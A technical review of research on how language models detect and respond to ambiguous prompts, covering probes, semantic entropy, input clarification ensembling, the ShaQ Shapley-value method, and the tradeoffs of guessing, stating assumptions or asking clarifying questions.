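About half of the sentences in the "structure" column are ambiguous, so random guessing would score about 50%. Only Gemma 7B beat that, by answering "yes" to almost everything. This greatly lowered its scores on the other two sets, where most sentences are clear.

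For most models, the random and rhyming replacements caused the most errors. Some of these errors are debatable. The grammar of "The man saw the woman with the book" still allows both structures, so a linguist could defend calling it ambiguous. The dataset labels it clear because only one reading is plausible, and plausibility is what a user would normally care about.

Somewhat newer models had similar difficulty in Chinese. In *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 5,712 Chinese phrases and sentences, 42% of them ambiguous, and asked models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families whether each one was ambiguous. When the models gave one-word answers, they were right between 43% and 63% of the time. Always answering "no" would have been right 58% of the time. Reasoning step by step helped in most cases.

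The same study found that when models translated a sentence into English several times, the translations varied more in meaning if the sentence was ambiguous. So a model's translations can reflect an ambiguity that the model fails to identify in its yes-or-no answers.

### What probes find inside a model

A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for information in a model's vectors. Researchers run the model on sentences that they have already labeled and record a vector h for each one from a particular layer. They then choose weights w and a constant b so that

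P(ambiguous) = σ(w · h + b)

is high for the ambiguous sentences and low for the clear ones. The term w · h multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results, and σ turns the total into a probability. The language model itself doesn't change. Finally, the researchers test the probe on sentences that they left out when choosing the weights.

*Trick or Neat* tested Llama 3 and Gemma 7B on 142 variants of the telescope sentence and found that probes did much better than the models' own answers. From layer 5 onward, a probe on the vector for the last noun or the final punctuation mark was right at least 90% of the time. A probe at the end of the prompt, where the model starts its answer, reached 85% to 90% accuracy from layer 12.

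This proves that a weighted sum can distinguish the vectors for the two groups of sentences, but not that the difference it detects is ambiguity. All 142 sentences are versions of one sentence, and whether a version is ambiguous depends mostly on whether its last noun is something people look through. A probe that separated telescopes and binoculars from books and dresses would score well without any information about the two readings.

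The results for the verb are also a reason for caution. In these left-to-right models, the vector for "saw" can't contain information about a later noun, yet probes on the first noun and the verb were right 60% to 70% of the time. The probes may have relied on other words that the researchers had replaced, or favored the more common label. The researchers suspect that memorization plays a part, because the original sentences appear in textbooks and online.

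One way to check a probe is to compare it with classifiers that use only the text. *Structured but Silent* (2026) did this for a different property, the capabilities a request requires, using 220 requests with misleading wording. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 79% of the time, while two text-only classifiers were right about 62% of the time. A similar comparison for ambiguity would show how much of a probe's success comes from individual words.

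*Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes of the models' internal activations distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones with 91% to 97% accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. A probe that used only one to three of the thousands of numbers in an activation vector did nearly as well. But the clear questions were rewrites of the ambiguous ones with a detail added, such as a year or a country, so a probe could succeed by detecting length or detail instead of ambiguity. The signal appeared before layer 5 in all three models, which would also fit that explanation.

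Zhang and colleagues also tried the probes on 1,000 trivia questions, most of them clear, and the probes classified at least 89% of the questions as clear. This only partly answers the objection, because trivia questions also tend to be detailed. A harder test would use short questions with one answer, and AmbigQA contains many of those.

Even if a probe detects ambiguity, the model may not use that information. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that could tell true statements from false ones in a model's early to middle layers. In later layers, the distinction was either lost or no longer in a form that a linear probe could detect. Something similar could happen to information about ambiguity before the model answers.

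To test whether the models use the information that the probes detect, Zhang and colleagues took questions the models had answered directly and altered the few internal numbers the probes relied on most. After a change to three numbers, Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer or asked for more detail on 52% of the AmbigQA questions. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, with only one number changed in each, did so on 18% and 13%.

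These numbers clearly affect whether a model answers. However, Zhang and colleagues chose how to change them by comparing clear questions with questions where the model had declined to answer or asked for clarification. The change may therefore make the model more likely to decline in general. Testing it on clear questions would help settle this, because a model that had become more sensitive to ambiguity should still answer them.

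### Judging questions and answering them

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, May 2026) compared what models say about ambiguity when asked about it with what they do when they are only asked to answer a question. The study used 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 ambiguous and 425 clear. It tested ten models: six from OpenAI, two from Anthropic's Claude family and two from the Qwen family. The newest OpenAI model was GPT-4.1. The paper calls the Claude models 3.5 Sonnet and 3.5 Haiku, but one of its tables lists identifiers for the 4.5 versions.

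In one setting, the models had to label each question as ambiguous or unambiguous, explain why and list any interpretations. In the other, they had to answer the question, and GPT-5 nano checked whether each response contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. The table shows the results when the models were given only the question.

| Model | Called ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Called ambiguous: clear questions | Asked the user: ambiguous questions | Asked the user: clear questions |
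|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
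| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Eight of the ten models recognized about 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions, but they hardly ever asked what the user meant. GPT-4.1 asked for only two questions out of 575 (0.3%). Seven of the models answered more than 95% of the ambiguous questions, and refusals were very rare. Claude Haiku asked most often, but it asked about clear questions just as much, so its questions don't show that it noticed the ambiguity.

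Su and Cardie repeated both tests with passages from Wikipedia added to the prompt. The passages raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. The models also asked for clarification even less often. Claude Sonnet's rate on ambiguous questions fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. Claude Haiku's rate fell from 4.9% to 2.4% on ambiguous questions and from 5.4% to 0.5% on clear ones, so with the passages it was more likely to ask for clarification when a question was ambiguous than when it was clear.

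When the models judged whether questions were ambiguous, the passages made many of them more likely to call a question clear. With the passages, for example, GPT-4o correctly identified 64% of the clear questions, up from 38%, but only 62% of the ambiguous ones, down from 80%. Su and Cardie think that models treat the passages as a sign that a question can be answered. That may be part of the explanation, but the average of the two rates rose for nine of the ten models, so the passages also seem to have helped them distinguish clear questions from ambiguous ones.

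Su and Cardie had GPT-5 sort the reasons given for the ambiguous questions that each model had recognized. Nearly all the models cited a name shared by several people or things more often than people did. They less often cited scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", where the answer could be a continent or a single battle. A model can therefore be counted as recognizing an ambiguity when it has identified a different one.

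### How much the models knew

Su and Cardie conclude that the models can recognize ambiguity but don't show it, and they suspect the cause is training that rewards direct answers. The claim that the models don't show it has good support. GPT-4o called 80% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous but asked for clarification on only 0.5% of them, so it must have answered nearly all the questions it called ambiguous without asking.

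A response that doesn't ask for clarification isn't necessarily a silent guess, meaning an answer based on one reading that doesn't mention the others. A response that gave both players named Clay Matthews, or began with "Assuming you mean the younger one", would count as an answer because GPT-5 nano had no separate label for it. GPT-5 nano's labels were also somewhat inconsistent. It found refusals or clarifying questions in only 0.3% of GPT-4.1's responses to ambiguous questions and classed 91.7% as answers and nothing else, which leaves 8% in neither group.

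The evidence for "knowing" is weaker. GPT-4.1 called 75.5% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 51.8% of the clear ones. Only the difference of about 24 points reflects any ability to tell them apart, because a model that said "ambiguous" at random 52% of the time would do so equally often for both kinds of question. For Qwen2.5-14B, the difference was less than 2 points. With ambiguous and clear questions weighted equally, the ten models' accuracy ranged from 51% to 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o called 65% of the rewritten questions ambiguous, although each rewrite was supposed to have a single answer.

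The prompt probably contributed to this. It defined an ambiguous question partly as one that "could refer to different entities, time periods, or contexts", which is true of almost any question if it is read closely enough. A model that lists interpretations after such a hint may not have considered them when it answered the question without the hint.

Some tests reveal in advance that the prompt is ambiguous. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) gave models a list of ambiguity types and asked them to name exactly three in each business task, because the researchers had planted three. GPT-5.1 got 88% of them right and DeepSeek 3.2 got 83%. The result shows that newer models can classify ambiguities when told they are present, but the test gave them no way to answer that a task was clear.

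AmbigQA's labels are another difficulty, because Min and colleagues counted a question as ambiguous even if one reading was much more likely. Somebody who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out probably wants the date it opened in cinemas, so a model could have information about the premiere and still reasonably leave it out. A model that calls a question ambiguous when the label says it is clear may occasionally have found an answer that the crowdworkers missed.

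A better way to test for hidden knowledge is to keep the task the same and change only whether the prompt hints at ambiguity. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) did this with 211 multi-step search tasks, mostly in Chinese. The researchers made some steps ambiguous, for example by replacing an identifying detail with one that several people or works shared. At each step, a model could search, answer or ask a simulated user. One version of the prompt didn't mention ambiguity, and the other reminded the model to watch for it and ask if necessary.

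A model got credit for detecting an ambiguity only if it asked about it. Tao and colleagues combined two measures into one score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision, P, is the share of the model's clarifying questions that were about a real ambiguity. Recall, R, is the share of ambiguous steps where it asked the right question. The table shows three of the ten models that completed both versions, and the average of all ten.

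| Model | F1, no hint | F1, hint | Final answers correct, no hint | Final answers correct, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.5% | 75.6% | 40.8% | 53.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.9% | 68.9% | 39.8% | 38.9% |
| Qwen3.6 Max | 16.0% | 51.8% | 12.3% | 14.6% |
| Average of ten | 45.3% | 64.9% | 28.6% | 33.7% |

With the hint, the share of all steps, clear or ambiguous, at which the models made the right choice about asking rose from 59% to 69% on average, so they weren't just asking more questions everywhere. They could evidently recognize many ambiguities that they hadn't raised without the hint, which supports Su and Cardie's idea better than Su and Cardie's own data do. It is unclear whether the models had already noticed these ambiguities and not asked, or looked for them only because of the hint.

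Dutta and colleagues found that, without a hint, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 still tried to settle an ambiguous request in their first response. These models are newer than the ones Su and Cardie tested, so the problem hasn't gone away. Some ambiguities are easier to notice than others. In the search tasks, models often did better when the user's description contained a false detail, because the search results contradicted it. When a description fit several people or works, each looked like a good answer, and the models tended to choose one and continue.

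## Finding which phrase causes the uncertainty

A user warned only that a prompt is ambiguous still has to work out what to fix. For example, if they asked whether the man in the suit went to the bank to make a deposit, they could explain who the man is, what kind of bank it is, or both. To find out which explanation would help, researchers measure how much a model's answers vary before and after a clarification.

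### Why varied answers are not enough

The simplest way to measure a model's uncertainty is to ask it the same question several times and see how much the answers differ. Two wordings of one answer shouldn't count as a disagreement, so *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) proposes semantic entropy, which adds up the probabilities of answers with the same meaning and then calculates the entropy over those meanings.

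Suppose a model answers the question about the deposit ten times, and six of the answers mean "yes" and four mean "no". The semantic entropy is 0.971 bits. A clear question, such as whether a particular bridge opened before 1900, could produce the same split if the model has only patchy information about the bridge. The entropy alone therefore doesn't show whether the user needs to clarify the prompt or find a better source.

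*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses the measure for the second kind of problem, to detect confabulations, which are arbitrary and incorrect answers.

Answers can also vary when the question is clear and the model knows the subject. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* compares "What is the capital of Georgia?" with "Where is the Colosseum?" Tbilisi and Atlanta can't both be right under one reading of the first question, but Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct answers to the second. The paper therefore counts a question as ambiguous only if its valid answers conflict under a single reading. By this standard, 206 AmbigQA questions are clear even though earlier methods flagged them as ambiguous.

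Models also commonly make the opposite mistake, giving the same answer every time to an ambiguous question. For *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) wrote 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question had a single answer, one accepted any of several answers, and one lacked a detail that a reader would need. They tested 16 measures of uncertainty on GPT-4.1 and four open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

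Uncertainty scores were higher when several answers were valid. A model that picks at random among four equally good answers has an entropy of 2 bits, even though every answer is correct. Ambiguous questions had lower scores than clear questions that the models got wrong. The models usually answered only one reading of an ambiguous question, with apparent confidence. Semantic entropy identified bad answers less well in both situations. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.59 for single-answer questions, 0.43 for questions with several valid answers, and 0.44 for a mix of single-answer and ambiguous questions.

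*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that scores based on the consistency of a model's answers are guaranteed to track the model's lack of knowledge only if the input has no ambiguity.

### Splitting the uncertainty in two

In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) try to separate uncertainty caused by an unclear prompt from uncertainty caused by missing knowledge. They have a model answer clarified versions of the prompt. For the question "Who is the president of this country?", the clarifications might specify the United States or France. If the model answers consistently for each country but differently across countries, the question was unclear. If its answers still vary when the country is specified, the model probably lacks knowledge.

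Let Y stand for the answer and C for the clarification. H[Y] is the entropy of all the answers pooled together, and H[Y | C] is the average entropy of the answers to each clarified version. The difference between them is the mutual information of Y and C:

I[Y; C] = H[Y] − H[Y | C]

This is the average number of bits of uncertainty that a clarification removes. It is zero if the clarification makes no difference to the answer. Moving one term to the other side gives the split that input clarification ensembling uses:

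H[Y] = I[Y; C] + H[Y | C]

Clarifying the input removes part of the total uncertainty. Researchers often call this part aleatoric uncertainty and the remainder epistemic uncertainty.

The equation is true by definition, so any error comes from how people interpret its two terms. Treating the remainder as a lack of knowledge assumes that the clarifications remove all ambiguity and leave only one correct answer. But "Name an animal that lives in the desert" needs no clarification and still has many correct answers, so the method would attribute the variation to the model's lack of knowledge. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that their second term differs from the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, and they focus on the first.

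Pooling the answers to clarified versions also helps with the problem that Goloburda and colleagues found. If a model always takes "bank" to mean a financial institution, repeating the question will never reveal the other reading. Input clarification ensembling has the model answer a clarified version of the question for each reading.

Hou and colleagues tested the method on 200 AmbigQA questions, with GPT-4 writing the clarifications and GPT-3.5 Turbo answering them. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen ambiguous question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clear one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect method gives 100%. Input clarification ensembling reached 71.7%, compared with 54.9% for semantic entropy. It reached 89.8% when given the clarifications people had written for the dataset. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be finding the right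 clarifications, which is unsurprising because the ambiguity in these questions may only become apparent after some research.

### Dividing the uncertainty between phrases

Input clarification ensembling gives one score for the whole prompt. Clarifying each phrase separately can show how much it contributes to the uncertainty. In the invented example of the man and the bank, the probabilities were 60% for an ordinary man at a financial bank, 20% for a robber at a financial bank, and 20% for an ordinary man on a riverbank. Suppose the answer is "yes" for the first reading and "no" for the other two. The probability of "yes" is then 60%, and the entropy of the answer is 0.971 bits.

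Suppose the user explains who the man is. There is a 20% chance that he is a robber, which makes the answer a definite "no". There is an 80% chance that he is an ordinary man, in which case "yes" has a probability of 75% and 0.811 bits of uncertainty remain. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 0.8 × 0.811 = 0.649 bits. The calculation for the bank is the same.

| What the user clarifies | Uncertainty that remains | Uncertainty removed |
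|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.971 bits | 0 |
| Only the man | 0.649 bits | 0.322 bits |
| Only the bank | 0.649 bits | 0.322 bits |
| Both | 0 | 0.971 bits |

Either clarification removes 0.322 bits of uncertainty if it comes first and 0.649 bits if it comes second. Neither number is a good measure of a phrase's share of the uncertainty. Assigning 0.322 bits to each phrase gives a total of 0.644 bits, which is less than the 0.971 bits the two clarifications remove together.

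The larger numbers are leave-one-out scores, which measure how much uncertainty a phrase adds when every other phrase is clear. These scores add up to 1.298 bits, more than the prompt's total uncertainty of 0.971 bits, because an answer that depends on both phrases is counted twice.

Leave-one-out scores can also be far too low. Suppose a user writes "He is at the bank. Does the bank close at night?" Both mentions refer to the same bank, and the two senses are equally likely. A financial bank closes at night and a riverbank doesn't, so the uncertainty is one bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no answer. Explaining either mention also explains the other, so the second explanation adds nothing and both leave-one-out scores are zero.

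The Shapley value avoids both problems by averaging over every order in which the user could clarify the phrases. It comes from a 1953 proposal in game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. If there are n phrases, the Shapley value of phrase k is

φₖ = Σ [ |A|! (n − |A| − 1)! / n! ] × ( v(A ∪ {k}) − v(A) )

The sum runs over every set A of other phrases, including the empty set, and |A| is the number of phrases in A. The value v(A) is the uncertainty that clarifying the phrases in A removes, so the last bracket is how much more uncertainty clarifying phrase k removes. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the phrases in which exactly the phrases in A come before k. With three phrases, k comes first in a third of the orderings, last in a third, and second after a particular other phrase in a sixth.

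With two phrases, each one comes first half the time. The man and the bank therefore both get

½ × 0.322 + ½ × 0.649 = 0.486 bits

and the two values add up to the total of 0.971, apart from rounding. The two mentions of the bank that closes at night get ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 bits each, which add up to one.

A Shapley value is a phrase's fair share of the total uncertainty, but it doesn't predict how much uncertainty a single clarification will remove. A user who explains only who the man is can expect to remove 0.322 bits, rather than the Shapley value of 0.486 bits. The actual amount depends on what the user says. "He's a robber" removes all the uncertainty, while "he isn't a robber" leaves 0.811 bits.

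### How ShaQ estimates the scores

Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, had already used Shapley values to explain uncertainty in models with a fixed list of inputs, such as the columns of a table. A prompt has no such list. In May 2026, Lee and colleagues published ShaQ, a method in which language models find the phrases and write the possible clarifications. It has six steps:

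1. A model marks the ambiguous spans in the prompt. If the ambiguity comes from something missing, the model marks the place where it belongs. "Who won the world cup?", for example, lacks a sport and a year.
2. A model writes up to three premises for each span, such as "The bank is the side of a river." Each premise should be a common reading that leads to a different answer.
3. A model answers the prompt under every combination of premises, five times for each combination. Two spans with three premises each have nine combinations, which means 45 answers.
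4. A model sorts all 45 answers into groups with the same meaning.
5. A program calculates the average entropy for every subset of clarified spans.
6. The program uses these averages to calculate each span's Shapley value.

The fifth step needs no more answers from the model. To find out what happens when only the man is clear, the program takes each premise about the man and averages its answers over all the premises about the bank.

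Lee and colleagues average the same answers rather than having the model answer partly clarified prompts. Separate samples of answers differ by chance, which could make a clarification appear to add uncertainty. Averaging the same answers prevents this, because the entropy of an average of several distributions is never lower than the average of their entropies. Each additional clarification therefore lowers the average uncertainty or leaves it unchanged.

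### Premises that contradict each other

Lee and colleagues chose Shapley values because ambiguous phrases depend on one another. However, ShaQ combines its independently written premises as if the phrases were independent, and gives every combination equal weight. As a result, some of its prompts are implausible, such as one that asks whether a robber on a riverbank went there to make a deposit.

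Other prompts would lead to stranger combinations. With "The pitcher threw it", ShaQ could combine the "jug" meaning of "pitcher" with the throwing of a ball. If a prompt mentions the same bank in two sentences, it could combine a financial institution in the first with a riverbank in the second.

For the man and the bank, the effect is modest. If ShaQ used two premises for each phrase, each of the four combinations would have a probability of 25%, and only one would give the answer "yes".

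| How the program combines the readings | Total uncertainty | Shapley value of each phrase |
|---|---|---|
| With the original probabilities | 0.971 bits | 0.486 bits |
| Independently, with 80% for an ordinary man and 80% for a financial bank | 0.943 bits | 0.471 bits |
| Independently, with equal weights, as in ShaQ | 0.811 bits | 0.406 bits |

The second row includes a 4% probability of a robber on a riverbank, and the result barely changes. Most of the difference comes from the equal weights, which give a robber the same probability as an ordinary man. The two phrases still get equal scores, so a user would receive the same advice.

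The problem is more serious when two phrases settle each other. For any two clarifications C₁ and C₂,

I[Y; C₂ | C₁] − I[Y; C₂] = I[C₁; C₂ | Y] − I[C₁; C₂]

The left side is the change in how much uncertainty the second clarification removes once the first is known. The last term measures how much knowing one reading tells you about the other. It is about 0.07 bits for the man and the bank, and one bit for two mentions of the same bank. ShaQ combines the premises independently, so this term is always zero. That leaves only a mutual information term on the right side, which can't be negative. In ShaQ's estimates, clarifying one phrase can therefore never reduce the average contribution of another, even though this happens when one clarification makes another unnecessary.

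In the example with two mentions of the bank, half of ShaQ's combinations are contradictory, and the scores depend on how the model handles them. If the model follows the premise about the second mention, that mention gets the full bit of uncertainty and the first gets zero. The total is right, but a user would wrongly conclude that only the second mention is worth clarifying, when clarifying either one would resolve the ambiguity.

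Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they chose independent premises to keep the calculation manageable. They suggest adding a step that removes inconsistent combinations. This would let ShaQ represent phrases whose meanings determine each other, but the remaining combinations would also need sensible probabilities.

### Detecting ambiguous prompts

A prompt's ShaQ scores add up to an estimate of its total ambiguity, so Lee and colleagues tested whether this sum is higher for ambiguous prompts than for clear ones. They used AmbigQA and a balanced set of 150 sentence pairs from AmbiEnt. The table shows the AUROC. In the AmbigQA rows, the named model wrote the answers and grouped them by meaning.

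| Test and model | Input clarification ensembling | ShaQ |
|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, GPT-4 | 60.7% | 65.8% |
| AmbigQA, GPT-5.4 mini | 64.6% | 63.6% |
| AmbigQA, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| AmbigQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.7% | 64.8% |
| AmbiEnt, GPT-5.4 mini | 55.4% | 77.7% |
| AmbiEnt, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 50.7% | 72.0% |
| AmbiEnt, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3% | 76.5% |
| AmbiEnt pairs with several spans, GPT-5.4 mini | 53.4% | 80.1% |

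ShaQ isn't clearly better than the older method on AmbigQA. The sample had about 200 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance, and the older method did slightly better with GPT-5.4 mini. The older method also did worse in this comparison than in other studies. Hou and colleagues got 71.7% with it, partly because they gave the model writing the clarifications 16 solved examples similar to each question, while Lee and colleagues used the same three examples every time.

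The advantage on AmbiEnt is much larger and appears with all three models. It also doesn't depend on grouping answers by meaning. AmbiEnt has only three possible answers (the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open), so Lee and colleagues skipped that step, and ShaQ scored 78.1%.

The result for pairs with several spans is less certain than the others. The published scores are consistent with a group of 36 ambiguous pairs and only 11 clear ones, which gives the 80.1% score a margin of error of about 13 points. ShaQ is probably better than the older method on these pairs, but it is unclear by how much.

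ShaQ first asks a model whether the prompt contains any ambiguous phrases, and gives a prompt without any a score of zero. This step may account for some of ShaQ's success, and the Shapley values may add little. Comparing ShaQ with a plain count of the marked spans would help to test this. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar check on input clarification ensembling. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AmbigQA, counting the clarifications the model wrote gave an AUROC of 68.7%, compared with 72.0% for the full method.

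The comparison with leave-one-out scores is also inconclusive. Those scores did no better than guessing, with 50.4% on AmbigQA and 49.0% on AmbiEnt. But when a prompt has only one ambiguous span, the span's leave-one-out score equals its Shapley value by definition, and about two thirds of the AmbiEnt pairs had at most one span. At least part of the gap must therefore come from how Lee and colleagues estimated the scores. Leave-one-out scores based on separate samples of answers would contain the random errors that ShaQ's averaging avoids.

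### Whether it marks the right phrase

None of these results measures how well ShaQ finds the phrase responsible for the uncertainty, which is its purpose. Neither dataset marks the ambiguous words, so Lee and colleagues could test only the score for the whole prompt. For individual phrases, they give only examples.

ShaQ can correct a model that marks too many phrases as ambiguous. In one AmbiEnt pair, the first step wrongly marked "about two weeks", and in an AmbigQA question, it marked the name "ten commandments of computer ethics". Both phrases then got scores close to zero because the different premises about them led to the same answers. However, ShaQ can't correct for phrases that the first step misses, since they never get a score.

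Lee and colleagues also applied a version of ShaQ to staged interviews between doctors and patients. At each turn, GPT-4.1 had only the conversation so far. When a patient described phlegm as "pretty dark", the model marked the phrase, which could mean discolored or bloody. The doctor then asked about blood. This is good evidence that the phrase was unclear to a listener, but Lee and colleagues present only a handful of selected cases from 213 interviews. Counts of how often doctors asked about marked and unmarked phrases would be more informative.

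### Using the scores to rewrite a prompt

If the scores identify the right phrase, they should help somebody fix a prompt with fewer changes. Lee and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 act as the user. They gave it an ambiguous question from AmbigQA and the scores from one method, and had it rewrite the question. They then measured how much the entropy of the answers fell and how many words GPT-4 had added, removed or replaced.

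| Scores that the simulated user received | Change in entropy | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| ShaQ | −0.039 | 5.5 |
| Semantic entropy | −0.033 | 6.5 |
| Deep ensembles (varying the examples in the prompt) | +0.008 | 7.5 |
| Input clarification ensembling | +0.063 | 6.8 |

ShaQ did best on both measures, but the benefit was small. The rewrites reduced entropy by only a tenth, from about 0.375. ShaQ beat semantic entropy by only one word and 0.006 of entropy, and the averages are consistent with a sample of just 33 questions. ShaQ also came first in five other selections of questions, including some that the competing methods had rated most uncertain, but these came from the same pool and were no larger.

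The instructions may explain some of the difference in length. With ShaQ's scores, the simulated user was told to prioritize high-scoring phrases for "minimal clarification". The instructions for the other methods didn't include this hint. A fairer comparison would give every simulated user the same instructions and highlight randomly chosen phrases for some users.

The simulated user, GPT-4, also had no intended meaning. If it changed "bank" to "riverbank", entropy would fall and the rewrite would count as a success, even though a real user who meant a financial bank would be worse off. Real users know what they mean, so they might benefit more from a highlighted phrase than GPT-4 did. They might also ignore the scores, and the experiment can't show whether either would happen.

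### Cost

ShaQ's cost grows quickly with the number of ambiguous phrases. With three premises per span and five answers per combination, n spans require

5 × 3ⁿ

answers. That is 15 for one span, 45 for two, 135 for three and 1,215 for five. Input clarification ensembling needs 15 with the same settings, however many phrases are unclear. The main AmbigQA experiments, including the competing methods, took about 20,200 requests to the model.

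Several things reduce the computation required. The combinations all begin with the same prompt, so the software can process it once and reuse the result. Small models can write the answers, as the experiments with GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite show. Most prompts probably have only one or two phrases that affect the answer. Still, 45 answers are a lot to generate before replying to a casual question, and ShaQ seems better suited to checking a prompt that somebody will use thousands of times.

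### Uncertainty about answers and about readings

ShaQ and input clarification ensembling both measure uncertainty about the answer, not about what the user means. The man-and-bank prompt has three possible readings with probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, and their entropy is 1.371 bits. The entropy of the answer is 0.971 bits, because the answer is "no" for both the robber and the man on the riverbank.

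The missing 0.4 bits don't matter to somebody who only wants to know about the deposit, but they would if the next question were "Should I call the police?" Nahum and colleagues call this latent ambiguity. More generally, *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) notes that Shapley values calculated from different quantities are answers to different questions.

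Methods based on answers can also miss an ambiguity when the model lacks knowledge. "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?" has different answers for the 1967 and 2016 films. A model that knows only about the 1967 film might name Sterling Holloway under both premises, and the phrase "The Jungle Book" would then get a score of zero. A phrase can also score above zero when two premises mean the same thing but their wording leads the model to different answers.

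Nahum and colleagues tested how much the answering model matters by keeping the clarifications fixed and changing only the model that answered them. On AmbigQA, the AUROC differed by up to 4.2 points between a larger and a smaller Claude model, although a measure of the question's ambiguity alone shouldn't depend on which model answers.

One proposed method leaves out the answers. A model writes clarifications, groups those with the same meaning and estimates how likely each reading is. A program then calculates the entropy of the readings. Averaged over AmbigQA, questions about images and requests to databases, the method reached an AUROC of 63.3%, compared with 60.9% for the better of two methods that use answers. On AmbigQA alone, the two approaches were about equally good. They differed more in how much text they generated. The new method averaged 157 tokens per AmbigQA question and 196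 per database request, while input clarification ensembling averaged 645 and 5,073.

Leaving out the answers also has a disadvantage, because some differences between readings don't affect what the user wants to know. The method also gives one score for the whole prompt, so it doesn't identify which phrase causes the uncertainty.

*What Is a Clarification?* takes the opposite approach and counts only the readings that a particular model can answer. In its method, CircleClar, a model lists possible answers, writes a clarified question for each one, and then answers each clarified question several times. An answer stays on the list if the model reliably gives it again. If two or more remain, the model can offer the user a real choice. Most earlier methods performed close to chance at predicting whether a model could give at least two valid answers.

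A similar check could remove some of ShaQ's unusable premises before the compute-heavy step of answering every combination. However, a model that gives the same false answer every time would still pass.

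## Guessing, stating an assumption, giving several answers or asking

Suppose a user asks how many sacks Clay Matthews had in his career. The name could refer to either of two football players, a father and his son. A model could respond in at least five ways.

| Response | What the model might write |
|---|---|
| Silent guess | "He had 91.5 sacks." |
| Stated assumption | "Assuming you mean Clay Matthews III, he had 91.5 sacks." |
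| Several labeled answers | "Clay Matthews Jr. had 69.5 sacks, and Clay Matthews III had 91.5." |
| Vague hedge | "He had a lot of sacks, but the total depends on how you count." |
| Clarifying question | "Do you mean Clay Matthews Jr. or Clay Matthews III?" |

The silent guess is the best of these if the user means the son, because it is short and correct, but the worst if the user means the father. Nothing about 91.5 looks wrong, so the user may repeat it without learning that there were two players.

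Stating an assumption adds only a few words to an answer, and if the assumption is wrong, the user can see the mistake and fix it with one more message. This only works if the assumption is specific. "Assuming you mean the football player" sounds careful but doesn't help, because it doesn't name the player.

If a prompt could mean two things, a model can give a labeled answer for each. The user gets the right answer whichever they meant, but also has to read the other one, which takes longer if each answer is a page of code. If they meant something else, the labels at least show that neither answer fits. A model that has to act often can't use this approach, because it can't email only one of two people and also email only the other.

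The vague hedge contains no guess, so it can't be wrong, but the user gets no number and no hint about what to clarify. "If you mean the son, 91.5" is also a hedge, but it is much more useful because it names a reading.

A clarifying question adds an exchange even when a guess would have been right. It can prevent a wrong answer, but only if the user can answer it. For example, someone who has heard of only one Clay Matthews may not know whether he is "Jr." or "III".

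### What answering and asking cost in a conversation

Dutta and colleagues measured some of these costs with a simulated user. Each simulated user had a fixed list of preferences, which contained just enough information to pick out one reading. For the question about sacks, the list might contain only "the son". At each turn, the model could answer or ask a question, and the simulated user responded by the following rules:

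- If the model's answer violated any preferences, the user stated them.
- If the model asked about something on the list, the user gave the relevant preference.
- If the model asked about anything else, the user told it to use its best judgment.

The conversation ended when the answer fit all the preferences, or after ten turns. GPT-5 played the user and could reveal only what was on the list. A model that plays the user more freely can give away hints or make things up. Phi-4, a smaller model, made things up in 11% of conversations when it played the user freely and in none under the stricter rules. GPT-5.4, the model being tested, had an accuracy of 63% when GPT-5 played the user freely and 45% when Phi-4 did. Under the stricter rules, its accuracy was about 62% with either.

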